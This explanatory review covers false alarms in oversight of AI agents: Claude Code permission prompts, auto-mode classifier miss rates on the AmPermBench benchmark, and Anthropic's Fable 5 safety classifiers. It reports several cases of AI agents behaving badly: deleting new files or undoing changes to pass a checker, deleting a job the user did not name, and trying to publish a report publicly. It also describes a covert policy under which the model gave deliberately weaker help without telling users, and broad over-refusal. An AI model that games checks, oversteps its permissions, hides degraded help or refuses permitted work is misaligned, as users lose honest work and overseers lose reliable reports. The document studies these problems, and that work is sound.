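Lunghi and colleagues tested small and medium models that could not explore a project or run commands. *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) tested full coding agents, using Claude Code with three models. Wynter planted 31 defects in 25 proposed changes to open-source projects. Most of the defects broke a project's own rules, for example by adding a command without the required test. The agents worked on each change five times alone and five times with reports from CodeAssure, a commercial checker. The reports gave the location of each defect and the goal of the repair.

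The first two columns below show the share of runs in which the agent removed every defect, the code compiled and the new feature was still there. The other columns show in how many of 125 runs the agent removed the defects by deleting or emptying a new file, or by undoing the change.

| Model | Repaired, alone | Repaired, with reports | Deletions, alone | Deletions, with reports | Deletions, with reports but no deletion check |
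|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% | 13 | 7 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% | 31 | 2 | 29 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% | 44 | 0 | 17 |

The reports helped most when an agent could not work out the rule from the code. When the defect was visible in the code itself, such as a renamed function that other parts of the program still called by its old name, the models fixed it in 14 or 15 of the 15 runs without the reports.

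Deleting the new file satisfies the checker but also removes the requested feature. CodeAssure normally warns an agent that does this. With that warning turned off, deletions rose for all three models. A filter that measures only whether its alarms stop would count every deletion as a success.

CodeAssure, which Wynter's company sells, found all 31 planted defects, whereas nine free analyzers together found eight. The experiment therefore shows how agents respond to correct reports but provides little evidence about false alarms. On five changes with no defects, CodeAssure reported nothing that needed action, and the agents left the code alone. Without it, they usually edited the correct code.

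Some repairs also introduced new faults. With the reports, Haiku appeared to have repaired the code in 107 of 125 runs, but 21 of these repairs failed when Wynter built the code and checked the feature. Five of Sonnet's 118 apparent repairs also failed, as did 9 of Fable's 125. The agents could not compile code or run tests, so these failure rates may be higher than in normal use. Neither experiment separates new security faults from old ones that survived the repair.

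A narrow check can help without causing much damage. SWE-agent, an earlier coding agent that *Beyond Passing Tests* describes, undid an edit only if an analyzer found a syntax error or an undefined name. This check raised its score on a set of real programming tasks from 15% to 18%. These errors nearly meet Google's conditions for stopping a build.

### Whether agents suppress warnings

Lunghi and colleagues suggest letting a model contest a warning by explaining why the task needs the flagged code. *CodeCureAgent* already works similarly. One AI agent decides whether a warning is right, and another then fixes the code or suppresses the warning. The system accepts a change only if the project builds, the warning disappears, no new warnings appear and the tests pass.

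The agent judged 304 of 1,000 SonarQube warnings from 106 Java projects to be false positives that should be suppressed. Of the changes it made, 968 passed the automatic checks. The researchers examined 291 warnings by hand and found that the agent had classified 91.8% correctly and handled 86.3% correctly. Because the system rejects changes that cause new warnings, these results can't show how often an agent would introduce them without that check.

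The 30% suppression rate comes from a system designed to suppress false positives, so it doesn't show how often ordinary coding agents suppress warnings. None of these experiments counted suppression comments that agents added on their own initiative. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) comes closest, but it compared how agents worked with and without a project's existing suppression comments, and found a negligible difference.

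Researchers could count such comments in the public histories of open-source projects, as Hu and colleagues did for human developers. They would need to know which changes an agent wrote and whether a person asked for the suppression. They should also check whether the suppressed warnings were correct.

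## Claude Code: permission prompts approved without reading

The coding agents in the previous section read the warnings they received, but the evidence suggests that many people approve Claude Code's permission prompts without reading them. Anthropic has published figures on how users answer the prompts and how many silence them.

### What a prompt shows and how users stop it

In Manual mode, Claude Code reads and searches files without asking, but it asks for approval before it edits a file or runs a shell command. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command `npm test`, and four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for such commands; yes, and switch to auto mode; and no.

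According to another page of the documentation, *Configure permissions*, "don't ask again" lasts until the end of the session for file edits. For a shell command, it is permanent in that project's folder, so one click to dismiss a prompt can still have an effect a year later.

Users can also write allow-rules by hand. Two rules that look alike can differ greatly in what they permit:

```
Bash(npm test *)    # runs the project's tests
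Bash(python:*)      # runs any Python program
```

The second rule covers programs the agent has just written, and a Python program can delete files or start other programs. Anthropic considers rules like this essentially the same as allowing every shell command. They resemble comments that silence a check for a whole file, but they also let the agent act.

Bypass mode skips the prompts altogether. Users can still block particular commands with deny rules, which work in every mode, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*.

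### Approvals, allow-rules and bypass mode

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts. They were much more critical of plans, which Claude Code can present for approval before it starts work, and rejected 39% of them. Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts:

- 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands by June 2026, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.
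- 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had broad rules like the Python one above.
- 62% had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.
- 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

The 5% and 43% appear to be shares of all active users, which would mean that nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one. If they are shares of only the users who wrote rules, about half of those users wrote a broad one.

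If approving a command counts as taking no action, 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts were effective false positives by Google's definition. Google's limit for code review comments is 10%. Each of these prompts also delayed the agent's work.

### Why a high approval rate doesn't prove inattention

Most commands a coding agent proposes are harmless, so even a careful user should approve nearly all of them. If one request in 100 were harmful, a user who read every prompt and rejected only the harmful ones would approve 99% of requests, compared with 100% for a user who approved everything without reading. The approval rate therefore hardly distinguishes these users. The actual rate is lower than both, presumably because users also reject harmless commands they don't want.

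The comparison with plans has a similar weakness. People can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring another design. The 39% shows that users object to some of what Claude Code proposes, but it doesn't show how many commands they should have rejected.

The approval rate has also risen. In March 2026, Anthropic reported a rate of 93%, so the share of rejected prompts fell from 7% to 3% in about five months. This could be because users have grown more careless or because the agent proposes fewer bad commands.

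Some users may also have stopped reviewing each action in advance and instead interrupt the agent when something looks wrong. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new users interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also approved more actions automatically. Interrupting is too late if the agent has already deleted something the user can't restore.

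Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, faced the same difficulty with code review. They followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes that AI agents had proposed to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth to the last. Approvals of changes written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers had not become more lenient overall.

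Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code just as closely. But comments don't measure inspection directly. Better code gives a careful reviewer less to comment on, and the study didn't measure whether the code had improved.

### One dangerous command among the routine ones

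Measuring attention requires knowing which requests a user should reject, so Anthropic planted one in an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what behavior the study measured. Once per session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless because only the text had changed.

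The testers rejected the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If these testers had checked the commands the classifier allowed, they would have caught six more, raising the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. This may underestimate what a second check could add, because people might pay more attention if they saw fewer prompts.

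Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session rejected it about 17% of the time, while those who had already answered 50 or more prompts rejected it about 5% of the time. The decline is consistent with repetition wearing down attention, but Anthropic does not say whether it chose at random when to show the command, and people who reach 50 prompts may work differently from those who don't.

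Fatigue during the session can't explain most of the failures, since about 83% of testers missed the command even early on. Some may have brought the habit of clicking "yes" from other work. They also had little reason to worry about damage, because the code and the computer weren't theirs. Developers working on their own projects might do better, but people often take more care than usual when they know they're being evaluated.

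Anthropic sells the product that did better in the experiment, and it reports no false alarm rates from it. A reviewer who rejected everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. The classifier probably didn't get its lead by rejecting too much, since its false alarm rate was low elsewhere, but the experiment compares only how many commands each reviewer caught.

### Where people caught more

People did much better in an independent experiment with a different design. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve or reject every action blocked 59.6%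 of the ones that went beyond the task.

Several differences could explain the gap between 59.6% and 13.6%. Yan's participants answered only 18 prompts, and they should have stopped more than a third of the actions. Their prompts were in plain language and stated the recipient or amount, while Claude Code's testers had to spot a single bad command in technical text. The two groups also judged different things, since most of the unwanted actions in Yan's study were intrusive or wasteful rather than dangerous. Only four of the 34 participants blocked an unrequested call to the airport.

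A command can also be hard to judge even when the user reads it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but its effect depends entirely on what the script contains. Of 290 incident reports in that study, 80 involved actions that users had set the agent to approve automatically, and 31 involved prompts that gave users too little information. Incident reports leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong, so these counts don't measure how risky automatic approval or uninformative prompts are.

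Fewer prompts did not make people more careful in Yan's experiment. A third of the participants first chose whether to always allow, ask about, or never allow each of four kinds of action. They received 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unwanted behavior than participants who were asked about every action. Most of what got through did so because they approved it when asked. Part of this group joined after the original random assignment had ended, which somewhat weakens the comparison.

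Developers report paying more attention to permission requests than the tester experiment suggests. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who used AI agents for software work, then ran a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permissions. In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

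About three quarters also said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. This is sensible, but it requires users to read each prompt far enough to recognize the risky ones. The testers' dangerous command should have received this scrutiny but usually didn't. One developer interviewed saw little point in reading everything, because an agent that needs a click every ten seconds no longer saves time.

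### Auto mode as a remedy

Auto mode replaces most of the prompts with the classifier. According to Anthropic, Claude can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project folder without one, because users can normally review and undo those edits through version control. Other actions, including most shell commands, go to the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans toward blocking. In Anthropic's test on its employees' actions, it wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless ones. The second stage reasons about the flagged actions and cuts that rate to 0.4%, but lets more harmful actions through.

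Auto mode has more than 20 default rules for what to block, covering irreversible destruction, sending private data elsewhere, weakening security, and changing shared systems without review. For example, an agent whose user had said "cancel my job" picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode would block this because the job might belong to someone else. In another case, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public site instead, but auto mode stopped it.

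Auto mode also ignores allow-rules broad enough to permit any shell command or any Python program, because they would let the most powerful commands skip the classifier. Narrow rules still apply. The user's settings file stays the same, and the broad rules take effect again when the user leaves auto mode. Anthropic admits that its list of rules to ignore can't be complete.

After repeated blocks, Claude Code returns to asking the user for manual approval, or stops if no user is present. Anthropic says Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default.

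The remedy depends on sending false alarms to the agent instead of the user. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, then with a recall of 83% and a false positive rate of 0.4%, only about one block in six would be correct. People who saw so many false alarms would probably stop reading them, but the agent responds to a block by trying another approach.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. However, users chose their own modes, and some choose manual approval for risky work. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto, for instance, leaves auto mode whenever he works on live systems and checks each action by hand. Manual sessions may therefore offer more chances for serious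 damage.

Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. It describes auto mode as "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action, but a large improvement for someone who would otherwise use bypass mode. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode has been the default on every plan since version 2.1.283, so people who had been reading their prompts now get it too.

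### Why the miss rates differ so much

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode independently and found that it missed most of the actions it should have blocked. The paper's benchmark, AmPermBench, consists of 128 requests to delete branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Each request has a fixed list of the items the agent may touch. For example, "Cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" covers one job on a system where other jobs have very similar names.

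The agent attempted 253 changes, of which 142 affected something outside the list. The table sets the results beside Anthropic's, including those from simulated attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company:

| Test | Harmful or unauthorized actions missed | Harmless or authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions by Anthropic's staff | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Artificial attempts to send out private data | 5.7% of 1,000 | Not tested |
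| Dangerous commands in the tester experiment | 11% of 1,053 | Not reported |
| Apollo's attacks, after Anthropic had improved the classifier | 7% | Not reported |
| AmPermBench, actions the classifier checked | 70.3% of 91 | 31.9% of 69 |
| AmPermBench, all actions | 81.0% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 |

Chance can't explain the gap. Anthropic's 17% figure is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could easily be anywhere between about 9% and 30%, but not 70%.

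Part of the difference comes from actions the classifier never checked. In AmPermBench, the lists of jobs and stored files were files in the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it often edited these lists directly, which auto mode allows without a check. These edits made up 93 of the 253 changes, and 51 of the 93 were unauthorized. In ordinary programming, a user could usually undo an edit like this, so the 81% applies less to everyday coding than to projects whose files control live systems.

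The other 70.3% comes from commands that the classifier did check. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. Anthropic removed the explanations to keep the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision, and removed the output because it can contain hostile instructions. But the agent learns who owns a job from that output, so without it the classifier often can't tell an authorized job from an unauthorized one.

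The clearly dangerous commands in the tester experiment did not pose this problem, because the danger was visible in the text. Anthropic's 52 real cases were probably also easier than AmPermBench's, because they included only actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, and so left out mistakes that nobody noticed. Even so, in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized a risky action but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it, which is the kind of error AmPermBench looks for.

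On AmPermBench, the classifier blocked about 30% of the unauthorized actions it checked and 32% of the authorized ones, so a block was almost no evidence that an action was unauthorized. Ji and colleagues note that the agent retried some blocked commands one by one, which increased the number of false alarms. They tested one model on artificial tasks in April 2026, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the project. The benchmark shows a weakness with ambiguous requests but doesn't estimate how often auto mode fails in normal use.

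### Which predictions held

The prediction from open-source projects was the most accurate. Many users stopped the permission prompts by adding broad, lasting exemptions, and the share of users with allow-rules was still growing. It is less clear whether those exemptions later hid correct alarms. The 80 incidents with automatic approval show that this can happen, but Anthropic has not published which exempted actions the classifier would have blocked.

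Coverity's experience suggested that people pay less attention after many false alarms, and the drop from 17% to 5% fits this. The more specific prediction, that early and foolish alarms do the most harm, is untested because nobody has compared users by the kind of unnecessary prompt they saw. Google's limits suggested that people won't tolerate frequent interruptions that are nearly always unnecessary. The number of users who switched to bypass mode is consistent with this, although some may have wanted the agent to work while they were away.

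Facebook's case suggested that whether people act on a warning depends on when it arrives and who receives it. A permission prompt appears just before the action and goes to the person who gave the agent its task, but most testers still approved the dangerous command, so good timing was not enough. A prompt at that moment may still work better than a list the next morning, which the experiment didn't try.

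People don't always start out wanting broad exemptions. Yan's participants chose "always allow" for only 10 of their 140 rules and "ask" for 114, but they set these rules before seeing any of the day's prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of 16 people who already used AI agents, 13 said they clicked "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts. When a new design let them approve an action within set limits, such as one folder or one group of email addresses, they granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often.

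## Anthropic's classifiers: from the 2025 prototype to Claude Fable 5

Claude Code users can turn off most permission prompts, but ordinary users can't turn off the classifiers that stop Anthropic's models from helping with weapons or cyberattacks. It is therefore up to Anthropic to reduce the classifiers' false alarms. The company cut them sharply between 2025 and early 2026, then knowingly accepted many more in June 2026 when it released Claude Fable 5, a more capable model.

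### How written rules become a classifier

Anthropic calls its method Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a written list of the kinds of content that a model may and may not produce. It allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Sharma and colleagues turned such a list into a working filter in four steps:

1. People write rules that describe both the allowed and the forbidden content.
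2. Claude, Anthropic's own model, writes a large number of example requests and replies for each kind.
3. The team varies the examples, for instance by translating them into other languages and imitating the style of known attacks.
4. The team trains one classifier on the requests and another on the replies, and adds harmless queries from a contractor to reduce false alarms.

This method differs from a simple pattern because its rules also cover allowed content. The Semgrep rule about MD5 describes only what to flag, so it also flags a function that compares photos. A constitution can describe harmless subjects close to a forbidden one, and the classifier learns from many examples of both. If the classifier keeps making the same mistake, the team can rewrite the rule, generate new examples and retrain.

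However, the classifier learns from the examples and does not look up the rules when it decides. It can therefore misjudge a request that the rules clearly allow, especially if real users phrase their requests in ways the invented examples don't cover.

### From too many refusals to one in 2,000

The first prototype resisted attacks well but refused too many harmless questions. It also needed a lot of computing power, and the team doubted that such a system would be practical. The version that Sharma and colleagues presented in February 2025 raised Claude's refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, but raised its computing use by 23.7%. They measured the increase in refusals on 5,000 conversations, where it amounted to about 19 extra refusals. The increase was not statistically significant, and the true figure could have been zero or twice as large.

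By January 2026, the classifiers were refusing 0.05% of harmless queries, or one in 2,000. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports this figure for a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, as an 87% drop. The comparison is approximate because the older figure is an increase over a model without classifiers, the newer one is a refusal rate, and the two come from different models with different users.

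The first of two notable design changes was to have the classifier read the reply together with the request. The 2025 system judged them separately, but the same reply can be harmless or worrying depending on the question. A list of cleaning products that give off poisonous gas when mixed might answer a parent who wants to store them safely, or someone who wants to make the gas. Anthropic made this change mainly to catch attacks, and it more than halved the number that succeeded in tests with human attackers. The extra context should also help the classifier recognize harmless exchanges, although Anthropic doesn't report that effect separately. Running the new classifier on every exchange would have increased the computing required by 50%.

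The second change was to add a probe, a small classifier that uses the numbers the model already computes while it writes. When the probe flags an exchange, a stronger check makes the final decision, so the probe alone can't cause a refusal. Suppose the probe flags 5% of harmless exchanges and the stronger check wrongly confirms 1% of those. Users would then see refusals in only 0.05% of harmless exchanges. Auto mode's two stages reduce its false alarms in the same way. The whole system adds only about 1% to computing costs because most exchanges never reach the stronger check.

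The weak point of this design is that the second stage can't catch harmful exchanges that the first stage misses. If the probe catches 98% of harmful exchanges and the second stage confirms 97% of those, the system's recall is about 95%. The probe must therefore flag doubtful exchanges, which is acceptable because its false alarms take computing time but don't annoy users.

The lower refusal rate doesn't seem to have come from a laxer filter. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the new system and found only one serious weakness and no method that worked on every kind of forbidden question. But if only one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, most of the system's alarms are still false.

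### June 2026: a broad filter for a stronger model

These early classifiers mainly covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, had much broader classifiers that covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a small group of organizations that defend important software.

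When one of these classifiers raised an alarm, the system handed the request to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus was far better than a refusal, and reported that these fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions.

That figure counts sessions, while the 0.05% from January counts single queries, so the hundredfold difference overstates the increase. If fallbacks were spread at random, a rate of about 0.13% per exchange would be enough to affect 5% of sessions with 40 exchanges each. On this estimate, the average user met perhaps two or three times as many interventions as before, and some of them were correct.

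Anthropic made the biology filter broad on purpose. It no longer thought blocking a few questions about bioweapons was enough, because its models had become better at practical scientific work and it worried about well-funded groups with harmful aims. In one test, Mythos-class models did better than specialized software at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative to a broad filter was to hold the model back for weeks or months while the company refined the classifiers.

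The reasoning behind such a filter can be written as a comparison of costs. Let *p* be the chance that a request is harmful, *C* the cost of blocking a harmless request, and *H* the cost of letting a harmful one through. Blocking is the cheaper choice on average when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If one missed request does a million times as much damage as one false alarm, the filter should block anything with more than a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. Nearly all its alarms would then be false, even though it was working as intended. A fallback lowers *C* because the user still gets an answer, so it justifies even more false alarms. Anthropic doesn't publish such numbers, but its argument that misuse in biology could be catastrophic has the same form.

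The argument depends on two assumptions. *H* should include only damage that the block prevents, so it is small if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. *C* also changes as false alarms accumulate. A user may lose a minute to the first one but switch to a service with weaker protections after the twentieth.

Users noticed the false alarms at once. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the blocked biology questions became a running joke. One observer joked that the model still refused to explain how babies are made. As at Coverity, a false alarm silly enough to become a joke can do extra damage, in this case because the joke reaches people who have never used the product.

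### Limits that users could not see

The angriest reaction was to a filter that Anthropic expected to affect only about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic disclosed it in one paragraph of Fable 5's 319-page system card, the document that describes the model's safety tests. The model would deliberately give weaker help with some work on advanced AI systems, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, without telling users that it had held anything back.

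*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that AI researchers and developers protested within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, objected to losing access for his work in an underhand way. The next day, Anthropic apologized and said it would make the limits visible. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 and the user would be notified, as already happened for biology and cybersecurity. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the change on his blog but thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals.

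A hidden intervention does have an advantage against adversaries, who can recognize a visible block as the filter and try something else. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping the groups most willing to break its terms of use.

For an honest user, a hidden false positive is worse than a visible one. Someone who sees a block can rephrase the question, use another model or complain. Someone who gets a deliberately poor answer may spend days looking for the fault in their own work, or conclude that the model is bad at the subject. Users also have reason to doubt answers outside the 0.03%, because the filter could have caused any weak answer about AI development. The provider also loses feedback, as Google did when developers could hide warnings, because users can't report an intervention they can't see.

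The episode is weak evidence about how much people mind false alarms. Many critics objected to the secrecy, or to a leading AI company restricting other people's research, and would presumably have objected even if the filter had made no mistakes. The episode does show that a company can lose trust over a filter that rarely intervenes.

### July: one missed case and a broader filter

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code that demonstrated an attack. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

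Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure.

The company's own tests suggest that these extra false alarms prevented little harm directly, so *H* in the cost comparison was small for this behavior. Several less capable models, including some from other companies, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration.

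Anthropic defends blocking such requests as part of what it calls a safety margin. It sets the classifier to stop some requests that are probably harmless but close to dangerous ones, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the filter reaches only the harmless requests in the margin. Anthropic says this is what happened in the Amazon case. The margin also catches some harmful requests that the classifier would otherwise have wrongly allowed. However, it blocks people whose ordinary work falls inside it, and Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

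The events of June also show that a provider can face more pressure over misses than over false alarms. One publicized miss took the product off the market for almost three weeks, while thousands of false alarms would mostly bring complaints and jokes. A provider therefore has good reason to respond to a miss by broadening its filter, even if the miss did no harm.

### August to November: narrower rules

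On August 6, Anthropic updated the biology classifier. Over several weeks, staff had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now explain lab results and symptoms, teach biology and help doctors and nurses with more of their clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design were still handed over to another model, which by then was the newer Opus 5.

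The 85% drop in biology fallbacks allows a rough estimate of the original filter's precision. If the new classifier still caught every request that the new rules forbid, then all the fallbacks that disappeared were false alarms by those rules, and the launch version's precision in biology was at most 15%. Google's tool team would have switched off an analyzer with a far lower rate of false alarms, although Google was not trying to prevent a catastrophe.

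The assumption may be wrong, because a classifier can also produce fewer alarms by missing more harm. Anthropic says only that it verified that the new version "would still generally trigger" for harmful research and for dual-use research, which could serve good or bad ends. The August announcement gives no rate of missed harm for either version, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from more accurate classification and how much from a more permissive boundary. Anthropic could answer this question without revealing how to get past the filter by running both versions on the same expert-labelled requests and publishing the rates of false alarms and missed harm.

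How much a large fall in biology fallbacks reduces total fallbacks also depends on the product. If biology caused 60% of all fallbacks in a chat app and 5% in a coding tool, an 85% cut would reduce the app's total by 51% and the tool's by only about 4%. These shares are invented, but programmers clearly had less to gain from the August update than people with medical questions. The update also reached Anthropic's own apps and developer platform before the versions hosted by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so for a time the same question could trigger a fallback on one service and not on another.

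Programmers got their own update on September 1 with Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity and says Claude Code users could expect around 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber classifiers. Part of the reduction came from Anthropic allowing users to ask Fable 5.1 to find vulnerabilities in software, though not to write attacks that exploit them.

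At the end of June, Anthropic had listed the search for vulnerabilities among the ambiguous requests that it deliberately blocked. This task was also the main subject of the Amazon report that had led to the export controls. If a developer asked Fable 5 to check a program for security holes and got a fallback, the filter was working as intended, but two months later the same fallback would have counted as a mistake. A provider can therefore lower its false positives by improving the classifier or by changing which requests it forbids, and a single percentage doesn't distinguish between the two. Static analyzers have the same problem when a team deletes an unpopular rule, as Google did with some of AutoCommenter's guidelines.

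Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that blocked requests fell 55% in early tests. Anthropic maintains that the new safeguards protect as well as the previous model's.

It is tempting to multiply these reductions, but each figure counts something different:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Reported effect | What the figure counts |
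|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Launch of Fable 5 | Under 5% | Sessions with at least one fallback |
| July 1 | New cyber classifier | More false alarms | No figure |
| August 6 | Rewritten biology rules | About 85% fewer | Biology-related fallbacks |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer | Cyber interventions per Claude Code session |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 | 55% fewer | Blocked requests in early tests |

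The September figure compares Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 under its previous safeguards. Those safeguards already included the stricter classifier from July, so some of the reduction may have reversed the July increase.

### Why a low average can hide heavy blocking

Fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback, but they were not a random 5%, because the classifiers look for particular subjects and some people work on those subjects all day. *Claude Fable 5*, which the security company CovertSwarm published on its website the day after the launch, argues that for people in security "that 5% is the job", while most office workers would hardly notice the fallbacks.

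A hypothetical example shows how misleading an average can be. Suppose 4% of sessions belong to security and biology professionals, and 80% of those sessions include a fallback. Now suppose an update removes most false alarms on everyday questions but few on professional ones.

| | Share of all sessions | With a fallback, before | With a fallback, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 4% | 80% | 60% |
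| Everyone else | 96% | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| All sessions | 100% | 5.0% | 2.7% |

The average falls by almost half, but the professionals still get a fallback in most of their sessions, and their share of all affected sessions rises from 64% to 89%. Anthropic's August update followed a similar pattern. It helped patients, students and clinicians, but the company still advised against using Fable 5 for professional biology research or drug development.

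Tests of the models' abilities give some evidence of this concentration. Before Fable 5 launched, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ran it on an index of ten demanding tests. The model fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. This suggests that technical work sets off the classifiers more often than ordinary use does, although the figure isn't directly comparable with 5% of sessions, because one session can include many tasks.

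Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 allow a cleaner comparison because they are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Fable's stricter safeguards therefore lowered its score by about five percentage points, although some of that gap could be chance. The gap also understates how often the classifiers intervened, because Opus took over the tasks they flagged and probably solved some of them. On OSWorld 2.0, a test in which a model operates a computer, Anthropic instead counted every flagged task as a failure.

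A provider could publish its fallback rates by subject or by profession. Even the share of users who encounter a fallback in more than half of their sessions would be a better measure of the burden than the overall average.

### What users did after a block

Fable 5 left users few ways to respond. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page, describes the choices:

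- Users can accept the answer from Opus, which then stays selected for the rest of the conversation.
- They can switch back to Fable, though the classifier may raise another alarm because the original request is still part of the conversation.
- They can edit the message and try again, which Anthropic says often helps.
- They can turn off automatic switching, after which a flagged request pauses the conversation until they decide what to do.
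- Security professionals with a legitimate defensive purpose can apply for verified access.

None of these settings turns the classifier off. A user who doesn't switch back gets the weaker model for the rest of the conversation, so one false alarm early in a long session can affect hours of work but still counts as one session in Anthropic's statistics.

Some false alarms must also have been hard to understand. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its stored notes about the user, so text that the user never typed or saw can trigger a fallback. Editing the message is then unlikely to help. Users who see a notice that names the new model but not the offending passage are in much the same position as developers whose analyzer doesn't explain its warnings.

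To make organized attacks more expensive, Anthropic also charges users for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers block before the model writes anything. It chose these categories because they had the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. It doesn't charge for early blocks in other categories, including cybersecurity. This suggests that Anthropic considered its cybersecurity classifiers less reliable.

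Developers who built products on Fable 5 had a harder time. A flagged request sent through Anthropic's API got only a refusal unless the developer had set up a fallback. Constantin mentions users who reported that harmless requests had stopped their sessions mid-task. A person in a chat can carry on with Opus, but an automated program that isn't built to handle a refusal may fail.

The evidence that anyone left Claude is anecdotal. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. His customers are probably not typical, because they had already chosen a service that makes it easy to change models, and his business benefits when they do. Axios also describes the interventions as a major criticism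 among developers, but gives no figures for how many used Claude less or stopped using it.

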